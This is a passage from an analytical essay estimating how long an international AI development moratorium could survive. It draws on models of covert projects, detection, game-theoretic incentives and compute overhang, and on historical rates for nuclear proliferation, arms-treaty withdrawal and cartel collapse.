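| 100 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 0.2% |

Critics have found several problems with the model. It relies on only three cases, all of them secrets that came out, so they provide no evidence about secrets that never did. Most of the 30,000 people counted for PRISM were agency staff who knew nothing about the programme, so the true leak rate per insider is higher. The Tuskegee doctors published papers about their study while it was running, so it was hardly a secret. Grimes's formula also contains a mathematical error. If the number of insiders shrinks over the years, the formula can make the total chance of exposure go down, which is impossible.

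The individual rates in the table are therefore not very reliable. The dependence on N is more reliable, because for small groups the chance of a leak is nearly proportional to the number of people who could talk. Shrinking a project from 1,000 people to 100 cuts its expected leaks by about 90%. Even at the FBI's rate, a one-year project with 100 insiders would have a 98% chance of not being exposed by a leak.

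Governments would also recruit sources and intercept messages to find secret projects, and a treaty could offer whistleblowers money and asylum. If these efforts raised the FBI's rate tenfold, a team of 100 would have about a 22% chance of exposure each year. A team of ten would still have only about a 2% chance, and its members might live under a government that punishes informers more harshly than the United States does.

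### When evasion improves faster than detection

Inspectors will also get better tools, so the chance of stopping a secret project in time depends partly on which side improves faster. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models this contest for nuclear weapons. In the model, technologies that help a state build a bomb secretly start with a score of 20, and technologies that help others detect it start with a score of 50. The evaders' score rises smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, because commercial products such as AI and 3D printing keep improving. The detectors' score rises in steps, because governments have tended to upgrade their monitoring after a crisis.

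The chance of detection depends on the gap between the scores. Detectors find 98% of secret programmes when they are 10 points ahead and about 12% when they are 10 points behind. The chance never drops below 10%. Allison and Herzog assume that new attempts begin at a rate of 5% a year, based on ten advanced states that each have a 0.5% annual chance of starting one. As a check, they count four secret nuclear programmes that became known between 1991 and 2024. Leaving out the two that began before 1991 gives a rate of 6% a year.

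The analysis then compares three speeds of progress in the evaders' technology, with and without a large early investment in detection. In some runs, states also become up to four times as likely to attempt a secret programme once evaders clearly have the advantage over detection. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

| Evaders' technology initially doubles every | Ordinary detection upgrades | Large early upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, states tempted | Large upgrades, states tempted |
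|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The bottom row shows the limit described earlier. Evaders overtake detectors after about a year and from then on escape 90% of the time, so the risk can hardly get worse unless more states try to cheat, in which case it more than doubles. Allison and Herzog conclude that when evasion improves this fast, restricting the evaders' technology or giving states fewer reasons to cheat is better than buying more sensors. They also find that when evasion is improving quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years helps more than doubling its size does.

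One of their results does not fit their formula. They report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but under the formula, the change only reduces the escape probability from 90% to 85% once evaders are far ahead.

For a long halt, the most important limitation is the ten-year horizon. In the slowest scenario, the large upgrades cut the risk from 16% to almost nothing. Allison and Herzog correctly say that the detectors stay ahead for the decade, but under their growth formula the evaders catch up in year 10.3. With ordinary upgrades, the evaders catch up in year 6.3, so the large upgrades delay this by four years.

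If detection were never upgraded again, the modelled chance of going twenty years without an undetected programme would be 65% with the large upgrades and 54% without them. Over forty years, it would be 26% and 22%. A burst of investment in inspection can make a ten-year deal much safer but do little for a forty-year one. Protecting the longer halt would require continued upgrades.

None of the model's scores comes from data, and Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the argument, not as a forecast. A halt could also slow the evaders' technology directly by restricting AI research, an option their model doesn't include.

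### The rising price of enforcement

Keeping the escape probability at 5% requires mw, the detection rate multiplied by the project's length, to stay at about 3. Inspectors therefore need a detection rate of 0.75 a year for a four-year project, 3 a year for a one-year project and 12 a year for a three-month project. As the required rate rose, projects would also be getting smaller, so each would be harder to detect.

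Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher cited in earlier sections) used this to argue against long halts in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He argues that because hardware and algorithms keep improving, governments would need ever stronger control over the whole world to keep a pause in place. *Introducing Plan A*, which supports a deal, partly agrees. It says some cheap measures could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities to ordinary hardware, but stopping it entirely might take measures that look authoritarian, or a general slowdown in economic progress.

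Monitoring would be inexpensive at first. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast episode on Plan A, put the initial hardware cost at less than $10 billion, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. About 99% of AI computing power sits in large sites that countries could declare. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers the worry about surveillance by noting that the rules would cover specialised chips costing tens of thousands of dollars each, not phones or laptops. Large numbers of weaker chips are a poor substitute for specialised ones, and the biggest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model.

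That is a good reply for the first years of a halt, but 0.1% is a thousandfold gap. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the gap closes in a little over six years. If it falls by a factor of 1.15 each year, the gap takes 49 years to close. Whether governments eventually have to regulate ordinary computers therefore depends mostly on how well they suppress research, and policing research is one of the more intrusive things they could do.

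New technology might make verification less intrusive. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable ways to verify several kinds of AI agreement and thinks research in the next few years could make them cheaper and less of a security risk. Harack is less hopeful about rules for mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons, where political resistance would be severe. Friedman notes that, according to Plan A itself, many of the systems it needs do not exist yet.

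Plan A predicts very high confidence by 2040 that no covert project exists, thanks to reliable lie detectors and methods that let inspectors check what a computer is doing without seeing private data. Without those tools, it still rates the discovery of a large project as very likely, but with less confidence. Lie detection is especially attractive for a long halt because it would work as well against a project of ten people as against one of ten thousand.

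The test would still have to reach the right ten people. As projects got cheaper, the group worth testing would grow from a few hundred officials and laboratory directors to everyone with the skills to train a model. If a million people were tested each year and 1% of them were wrongly accused, there would be 10,000 false accusations a year. Barnett's objection also applies to the best tool, unless that tool is extremely accurate.

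Enforcement need not keep getting harder, however. Barnett assumes that hardware keeps improving, but a ban on making new AI chips would leave a secret project with an ageing stock. AI chips may mostly fail after about five years of heavy use. If half of a hidden stockpile failed every five years and nobody could replace it, 1.5 million chips would shrink to about 94,000 after twenty years, a 16-fold drop. Algorithmic progress of 1.15× a year would roughly offset that drop over the same period, leaving the stockpile no more dangerous than at the start. At 3× a year, algorithmic progress would offset a 16-fold drop in about two and a half years.

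## When do the signatories themselves stop wanting the agreement?

Even if no secret project succeeds, a halt can end because a major signatory decides it would rather race. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long two rival powers would both prefer a joint pause in AI development to a race. In the main example, both prefer the pause for just under 19 months.

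### A leader, a follower and a head start

Two countries agree to pause for 36 months, with the follower six months behind the leader. If the follower cheats, it advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which is picking up methods the leader already has. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start, but it closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. The follower therefore needs 12 months, twice the original lead, to catch a leader that has stopped.

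Those 12 months are the leader's response window. If the leader discovers the cheating and restarts in that time, it keeps its lead. The six-month and 12-month figures are judgements that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project.

Gan also assumes that both countries keep building data centres during the pause, so their computing power doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a secret project that starts later has more chips to work with. It needs 8.61 months to catch up if it starts one year into the pause, and 5.74 months if it starts two years in.

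### The four payoffs

Each country's payoff depends on what both of them do.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan builds these numbers from simpler ones. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

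Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by advancing than by pausing, whatever its rival does, so both advance and get 1.0, although they would each get 2.5 if both paused.

Monitoring can change that, but it costs money. If inspectors would make m findings per month against a secret project, each country pays 27m. A cheater that they expose in time gets only 1.0, because its rival restarts and the race is on. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

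m × w ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) = 0.383

where w is the response window in months. Each country also has to prefer the monitored pause to a race, so the monitoring can't cost more than the 1.5 points that cooperation gains:

27m ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, or m ≤ 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9.

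| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the monitored pause would be worth 0.70 to each country and a race would be worth 1.0, so neither would agree to the pause.

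If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would remain supportable through month 31.8, when the model stops applying because the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. If they needed two months to respond by restarting, cooperation would stop being supportable at month 10.9 instead of 18.9.

### Most cheaters would get away with it

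At the start of the pause, a rate of only 0.032 findings per month, or one every 31 months on average, is enough to deter cheating. By the escape formula from the previous section, inspectors would then expose a secret project within 12 months only 32% of the time. This is enough because exposure cuts the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. With a 68% chance of escaping exposure, the cheater's average payoff is 2.5, the same as it would get by complying.

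A government that miscalculated, or cared more about winning than Gan assumes, would therefore succeed 68% of the time. If, for illustration, each of the two governments had a 1% chance a year of trying anyway, the covert hazard would be about 1.4% a year, nearly three times the reference case's starting rate.

Monitoring good enough to let only 5% of projects escape, the rate used in earlier examples, would leave these two countries worse off than having no agreement. Inspectors would need 0.25 findings per month, which would lower each country's payoff by 6.7 points, while cooperation raises it by only 1.5. Even if the countries gave up the whole 1.5 points for monitoring, 51% of projects would escape at the start of the pause.

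### What would stop the clock?

Gan's clock runs because computing power grows. A simplified version of the model, in which the follower's own research moves at a constant speed, makes this clear. If the gap is G, own research closes a fixed amount a each month, and diffusion closes a share δ of what remains, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

This formula doesn't depend on the date. G stays the same during a pause that both sides obey. If nobody adds chips or finds better methods, a stays the same too, and a cheater needs as long to catch up in year 30 as in year 1. Gan's proof that the window shrinks to zero also requires the follower's research capacity to grow.

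Most proposals for a long halt would restrict both chips and research, so the outcome depends on how much growth those limits let through. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so if computing power doubles every six months, research speed (a) doubles every year. If better methods count as extra computing power, the simplified formula gives the times below, starting from a 12-month catch-up time and a six-month lead.

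| What improves during the halt | Time until the window falls to 6.89 months |
|---|---|
| Computing power doubles every six months | 17 months |
| Methods improve 3× a year, chips do not | 21 months |
| Methods improve 1.3× a year, chips do not | 7 years |
| Methods improve 1.15× a year, chips do not | 14 years |
| Nothing | Never |

The first row is close to the 18.9 months that Gan's full model gives. With methods improving 1.15× a year, halving the cost of monitoring would extend the 14 years to about 27. If nobody replaced chips as they failed, as in the last example of the previous section, the window would stay near 12 months for decades, even with methods improving at that rate.

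Gan's 18.9 months is therefore a poor guide to how long a strict moratorium could last, though it applies better to deals like Plan A, under which signatories keep building data centres while holding AI capabilities back.

### How much depends on the payoffs?

Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control. The next table, in which survival is still worth 1 and only the value of control changes, shows that these values matter a great deal.

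| Value of strategic control | What happens in the game |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Cheating never pays, even without monitoring |
| 2 to 2.7 | Cheating pays, and the rival would rather wait than restart, so monitoring cannot deter it |
| 3 | Cooperation is supportable until about month 30 |
| 4 (Gan's example) | Until month 18.9 |
| 8 | Until about month 11 |

The first row matches the case made in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), which argues that restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If that is right, the two governments face no prisoner's dilemma and need inspectors mainly for reassurance. In Gan's game, this view can hold only if winning is worth less than twice as much as surviving.

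A higher risk of catastrophe can make an agreement harder to sustain. Gan also runs the game with the risks of the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At first no monitoring can deter cheating, because a leader that discovered a secret project would rather wait and hope than start such a dangerous race, and the follower knows this. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race looks safe enough that the leader's threat to start one is believable, and the agreement can be sustained from then until month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the first day, but a pause offers so little benefit that the agreement can be sustained for only about three days.

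### Two countries and a temporary lead

Cooperation gets harder when the two countries are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is already shorter than the critical window. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, two such countries would never sign an agreement.

If the two are also equal in capability, a cheater is ahead from its first day of cheating, and whether cooperation is supportable depends on how large a lead must be before the rival cannot recover. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is enough, cooperation is never supportable. If it takes a 12-month lead, cooperation is supportable until month 12.4.

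This is awkward for Plan A, which makes AI research public and lets China nearly catch up in chips. One of Plan A's authors, replying to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, concedes that China would have much less reason to want a deal if it caught up anyway, although the United States would have more.

The game has only two countries. Each additional signatory would have its own temptation to break the agreement and its own amount of time available to do so, and monitoring would have to be good enough for the signatory most tempted relative to that time.

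Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself, which may not hold in the main example. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader notices nothing for three years, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's. If winning meant building such AI first, cheating would gain the follower nothing. But this result depends on the leader restarting on schedule after 36 months. In a forty-year halt, an undetected cheater could have decades to finish.

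### A cut-off date or a yearly hazard?

Gan's game puts the end of the agreement at month 18.9, while Plan A estimates a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. Taken literally, the game implies that there is no risk of open breakdown before that month, and that afterwards there is no agreement both sides would accept.

Nobody knows when a signatory will stop wanting the agreement, and that uncertainty works like a rising hazard. Suppose the halt is equally likely to stop being worthwhile to some signatory at any time between year 5 and year 45. The hazard rate is then zero for five years, 2.5% a year just after that, 5% in year 25 and 20% in year 40. The halt has a 62.5% chance of lasting twenty years and a 12.5% chance of lasting forty. The hazard rises even though nothing gets more dangerous, because the breakdown must come by year 45 and each year without one leaves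 fewer years in which it can happen.

Unlike a yearly hazard, a date is something governments might see coming. They could try to delay it by paying for cheaper monitoring or adding terms that make cooperation worth more. In Gan's example, a verified promise that the follower will match the leader's safety research moves the date from month 18.9 to month 25.5. But a government that expects the agreement to fail in month 19 might start preparing for that in month 12. Gan's game treats each review date separately, so it does not show which effect would be larger.

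### Why else might a government leave?

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point to a drawback that Gan leaves out. According to Gan, they argue that arms control agreements are rare because the transparency needed to show that a state is complying can threaten its security. For example, inspectors who count the chips in a military data centre also learn where it is and something about what it does.

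Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not the security cost of exposing secrets. In the main example, the countries refuse to sign if the cost per unit rises from 27 to above 47, so a security cost about three-quarters as large as the resource cost would be enough to prevent an agreement. The amount of monitoring needed also doubles over the first two years, so each side may have to expose more secrets over time. This is another reason to keep the response window from shrinking during a long moratorium.

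States may also leave for reasons that have little to do with inspection. Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a state broke a rule but cannot give it a reason to stay as technology, leaders and relative power change. If each US presidential election had an illustrative 5% chance of producing a president who withdrew, the chance of avoiding a US withdrawal would be 77% over twenty years (five elections) and 60% over forty (ten elections). Laws that bind later presidents would reduce this risk, and Friedman wants them in place before any grand bargain.

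A war or a country outside an agreement can also end it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says the two main obstacles to extending it were Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that China's nuclear build-up had made the US arsenal too small. China was not a party to the treaty. An AI halt between two countries could also fail because of a third, even if both complied.

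Economic pressure would directly reduce the payoff from pausing. Gan treats pausing as a saving, because development costs 0.8 and a pause costs 0.2. If forgone medicines, profits and growth raised the cost of pausing to 0.45, neither country would accept the deal, even with a full 12-month window. Companies would argue that pausing costs too much. Tom Davidson notes in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that Nvidia has already successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips.

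Governments could also become less afraid of a race, especially if the halt works and nothing terrible happens. Suppose the window stays at 12 months because nobody adds chips or improves methods, but governments gradually lower their estimate of the danger of a race. Under Gan's other assumptions, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring cost once that estimate drops from 40% to below about 27%.

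Partial success in alignment research could have the same effect. If researchers halved the danger of a race, governments might abandon the halt while a 20% chance of catastrophe remained. That would be an open breakdown rather than an agreed end, unless the conditions for lifting it had been met.

Some changes could strengthen the deal. Plan A hopes for lie detectors, and a generation of officials might come to see the halt as normal. But even a small, constant hazard from elections, wars and lobbying would add up over forty years. The illustrative election risk alone averages about 1.3% a year, more than twice the covert hazard at the start of the reference case.

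### Would a late collapse do more harm than an early one?

Davidson objects that Plan A builds up "dry tinder" in the form of idle computing power. The plan pauses software progress from about 2030, while the world's stock of chips grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, the phase in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would be 25 times faster and take two weeks. If the deal failed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster and take less than a day.

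The figure of 600 is sensitive to the fivefold estimate, because the calculation multiplies by it four times. Larsen's range of 3.5 to 8 would make the explosion between 150 and 4,100 times faster in 2040. Something other than chips, such as experiments that have to run one after another, would probably limit the speed well before the top of that range.

Davidson sees two further conditions that could fuel an intelligence explosion. Plan A requires companies to publish new algorithms even when it bans their use, so a defector could start using them at once. Over the 2030s, more companies and countries also acquire enough chips and software to start an explosion of their own. These conditions also make leaving the agreement early more tempting, because anyone who fears that a rival will move first has a reason to move before it does.

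Plan A's answer is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's if the deal failed. Davidson doubts that governments would go through with the destruction. Fear of retaliation stops countries from launching nuclear attacks, but here it could stop China from punishing a US breach, because China would lose its own data centres if it destroyed the American ones. Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

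Friedman adds that such exposed assets invite seizure or a pre-emptive strike during a false alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before the destruction begins.

Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, accepts part of the criticism and suggests developing a version that holds AI back mainly by limiting chips instead of algorithms. This would remove much of the potential for rapid AI progress if the agreement collapsed, and it would be easier to enforce. Davidson leans the same way, partly because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them. The drawback is that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

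This is a strong argument for limiting chip production as well as training during a halt of several decades. If the stock of chips shrank 16-fold over twenty years, as in the earlier example, then by Davidson's rule an explosion starting at the end of that period would be about seven times slower than one starting at the beginning, at least until someone rebuilt the chip factories.

### What a pause leaves behind

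Researchers also work on safety in the years before an agreement collapses. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which grows each month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which grows with each gain in capability. A pause stops only the danger from training. Safety research during the pause lowers both dangers for every later model, so a pause is useful only if researchers learn enough to outweigh the danger from the models that stay in use.

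In this account, growing computing power makes an orderly restart safer. If computing power doubles every six months, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. But Davidson calls the same chips tinder, because they also make a disorderly restart faster.

Gan and Davidson also disagree about how dangerous speed is. In Gan's model, training is equally dangerous however quickly AI moves from one level of capability to the next. Speed does harm only by leaving less time to learn, and it shortens the exposure to each model. Davidson thinks a faster explosion is much more dangerous because people would have no time to notice problems or respond. His view seems more convincing when a year of progress takes a day, since almost any safeguard that depends on human decisions would fail.

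In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race, and a mutual pause with safety research lowers it to 27% after 12 months, 7% after 24 and 2.3% after 36. These reductions depend on the assumption that the first country to reach the end of the dangerous period removes the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance after 24 months is 79%.

The timing of a pause matters if the political will for one is limited. Gan cites a model in Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) in which a later pause can be worth more than an early one. One reason might be that safety research gets more productive when researchers can study stronger models. In that case, governments that could sustain only five years of restraint might do better to wait, as Plan A does by pausing in 2035. The case for waiting is weaker if nobody can be sure of stopping in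 time. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate a deal, and resuming as slowly as competition allows if negotiations fail.

*AI 2040 Plan A* uses the risk of collapse as an argument for restarting deliberately. In a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, it says it is better for the race to resume "sooner under good conditions, than later during a chaotic race". This argument holds only if conditions are good at the time of the restart. A government that restarted merely because it expected the halt to fail would itself cause that failure.

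The table shows how likely catastrophe would have to be after a late collapse for a halt to be worse than never starting one. This assumes that a halt lasting its full term leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe, and that the reference case's survival figures, 80.5% for twenty years and 34% for forty, cover every kind of breach.

| Chance of catastrophe with no halt | Twenty-year halt | Forty-year halt |
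|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 13% |
| 40% | No collapse could be bad enough | 58% |
| 80% | No collapse could be bad enough | No collapse could be bad enough |

Davidson likewise argues that dry tinder hardly matters to someone who thinks the default path will almost certainly end in disaster, but matters a lot to someone who puts the risk at 10%. For the second person, a forty-year halt that will probably fail is a bad bet if a late collapse is even slightly more dangerous than racing now.

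## What rates do past treaties, weapons programmes and cartels suggest?

Most of the yearly rates so far have been assumptions or expert judgements. This section uses observed rates for countries that sought nuclear weapons, governments that left arms treaties and companies that secretly fixed prices. A halt needs an average hazard of no more than 1.7% a year for an even chance of lasting forty years, and no more than 0.26% for a 90% chance. Most of the historical rates are above 1.7%, though none of them is for quite the same kind of event as a breach of an AI moratorium.

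### How often do countries seek nuclear weapons?

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists every known effort to get nuclear weapons since the late 1930s. Thirty-one countries at least explored the idea, 17 launched a weapons programme and 10 acquired weapons they could deliver. That is about one new programme every four and a half years and one new nuclear power every eight years between 1939 and 2017.

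Many of these countries did not break any promise. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons, took effect only in 1970. Since then South Africa, India, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired them. Four new nuclear powers in 47 years is a hazard rate of 8.5% a year. At that rate, the chance of going forty years without another would be only 3%.

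The NPT survived even though these four countries built nuclear weapons, three of them without having joined it. An AI halt would fail if anyone built even one dangerous system, so the relevant rate is the worldwide one, including non-members.

Bleek's counts also give a rough success rate for attempts. Ten of the 17 programmes produced weapons, or five of 12 (42%) if we exclude the five powers that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Earlier examples assumed that only 5% of secret AI projects would avoid being stopped, which would be a big improvement on that record. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, because few of the nuclear programmes faced inspections as intrusive as those under an AI moratorium would be, and some ended because a government changed its mind.

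Political scientists have also studied the risk of individual countries developing nuclear weapons. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) divided the path to a bomb into three stages and used hazard models to study which countries moved along it. Proliferation was strongly associated with economic development, outside threats, the lack of a great power's protection and weak ties to the world economy. Results like these rank countries by risk but do not give a yearly rate.

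CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that a 2016 study by Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared pairs of countries that seemed about equally likely to join the NPT, where one had joined and the other had not. The study estimated the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members.

These figures cannot be the rates at which countries in general start programmes. Among about 190 members, a rate of 1.14% would mean two new programmes a year, but Bleek found only 17 in the whole nuclear age. The figures make more sense if they include every year in which a programme was running, or if they apply only to countries like those in the matched pairs.

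If 1.14% is the chance that a tempted, capable member starts a programme in a given year, at least one of ten such members would start one in about 11% of years. That is close to the earlier example, in which ten capable actors each had a 1% chance of trying. If 1.14% is instead the share of such members with a programme under way in a given year, and each programme lasts ten years, new attempts would be about a tenth as common.

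### Can anyone predict proliferation?

The statistical models predict poorly on cases they were not built from. Solingen and Malnight report in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (2023) that Mark Bell tested the models' variables in 2016 and found that none consistently explained or predicted proliferation. The models predicted little better than an extremely simple one. Solingen and Malnight mostly agree with his findings, and add that experts already knew them.

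One reason is that nuclear programmes are secret and, as Montgomery and Sagan (2009) point out in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, their start and end dates are ambiguous. With so few cases, recoding one or two can change a study's conclusions. The causes of proliferation may also have changed. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, Kaplow (2024) fitted models to one period of the nuclear age at a time, tested them on other periods and found that these causes had shifted.

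Informal forecasts have done no better. Yusuf (2016) describes dozens, perhaps hundreds, of attempts since 1945 to predict which countries would get the bomb and when, and considers the record unusually bad for such a closely studied subject. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. People who expect an AI halt to collapse quickly could be too pessimistic in the same way, although we can't infer from Kennedy's error how far off they are.

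### How often do countries leave treaties?

More than 190 countries have joined the NPT, and in its first fifty years only North Korea withdrew, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. That is a withdrawal rate of 2% a year for the treaty as a whole, or about 0.01% a year for an average member. Neither rate fits an AI halt well, because the halt breaks down openly only when a major signatory leaves.

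Seven well-known arms treaties give a rough idea of how often that happens. The table shows years in force up to the end of 2025.

| Treaty | Years in force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (battleships) | 13 | Ended in 1936 after Japan withdrew |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 30 | Ended in 2002 when the United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 31 | Ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew, having accused Russia of cheating |
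| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 62 | Still in force |
| NPT | 56 | Still in force |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 51 | Still in force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 29 | Still in force |

Three breakdowns in 272 treaty-years is a rate of 1.1% a year, which gives an agreement a 64% chance of lasting forty years. The three agreements that broke down, taken alone, give a rate of 4.1% a year and a 20% chance of lasting that long. They may be the better comparison for an AI moratorium, because they limited weapons that major powers still thought might win them an advantage. Padding the full list with treaties that nobody has ever wanted to break would push the overall rate well below 1%.

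Studies of alliances usually count failures per war instead of per year. Leeds, Long and Mitchell's *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) found that states kept about three-quarters of their alliance commitments when a war between 1816 and 1944 tested them. If, for illustration, an AI halt faced a comparable test every twenty years, a one-in-four failure rate would mean about a 1.25% chance of a breach each year.

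### How long do cartels last?

A cartel is a group of companies that agree to keep prices high, often by limiting what each one sells. Each member could gain by cheating, and no court will enforce the agreement. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average and 654 years combined, so they ended at a rate of 12.4% a year. A moratorium that ended at the same rate would have less than a 1% chance of lasting forty years.

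Nearly 80% of the cartels ended when antitrust authorities stepped in, which has no counterpart in an AI halt. About one-sixth, or roughly 2% a year, had already collapsed because members cheated or outside competitors grew. Three vitamin cartels ended mainly because of rising exports from China, whose share of the world market for vitamin B6 went from 3% to 48% in two years. A country that stayed outside an AI halt could do similar damage.

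The 2% rate is probably too low, because some members left their cartels by confessing to the authorities. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over vitamins, confessed to a feed additive (methionine) cartel that no longer had much effect on prices. It did not disclose a more successful cartel in another chemical. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that a confession is often a business decision to defect. If so, members abandoned their cartels at a rate between 2% and 12.4% a year.

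Cartels in other samples were shorter-lived. Levenstein and Suslow's earlier survey, *What determines cartel success?*, found an average duration of about five years across many studies, which implies about a 20% chance of ending each year. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* found an average of four years among 120 Brazilian cartels, which implies a 25% chance.

### How often do conspirators get caught?

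A cartel also resembles a secret AI project in that the authorities are looking for it. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, used how long discovered conspiracies had lasted to estimate that an American price-fixing conspiracy had at most a 13% to 17% chance of indictment in a given year. Similar studies give about 13% for cartels convicted by the European Commission and 24% for those in developing countries.

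Many later writers dropped the words "at most". Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us ...?*, explain why that is a mistake. Suppose a cartel collapses by itself with probability k each year, and the authorities discover it with probability q if it has not collapsed. It survives the year with probability

(1 − k) × (1 − q)

We can estimate this product from how long cartels last, but we can't estimate k or q separately. If 15% of cartels end each year, the authorities might be catching 15% while none collapse, or catching 5% while 10.5% collapse. Harrington and Wei estimate that 17% of cartels end each year, whether caught or collapsed, after allowing for the possibility that discovered cartels differ from undiscovered ones.

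Even the upper limit, a detection rate of about 0.15 a year, is not very encouraging for a halt. It is only a fifth of the rate needed to catch 95% of four-year projects. At that rate, 55% of four-year projects and 86% of one-year projects would escape detection. Intelligence agencies looking for an AI project would have more resources than antitrust lawyers, but few governments would excuse a scientist who confessed as readily as the American authorities excuse the first cartel member to come forward.

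Set side by side, the historical rates differ by more than a factor of ten.

| Record | Event counted | Hazard per year | Chance of forty years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons since 1970 | Any country acquires them | 8.5% | 3% |
| Seven arms treaties | A major party's withdrawal ends the treaty | 1.1% | 64% |
| The three that ended | The same | 4.1% | 20% |
| International cartels | Collapse before the authorities act | 2% | 44% |
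| International cartels | Any ending | 12.4% | Under 1% |

The seven treaties' withdrawal rate of 1.1% a year covers only open breakdown. Adding the reference case's starting covert hazard of 0.5% a year gives 1.6%, which is just low enough to give a moratorium an even chance of lasting forty years if neither rate rises.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Public records miss breaches that stay secret. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Before the treaty took effect in March 1975, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian drug and vaccine organisation that hid a weapons programme. The programme as a whole came to employ tens of thousands of people.

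In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a violation, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes and defected to Britain in 1989, was the first senior insider to expose the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

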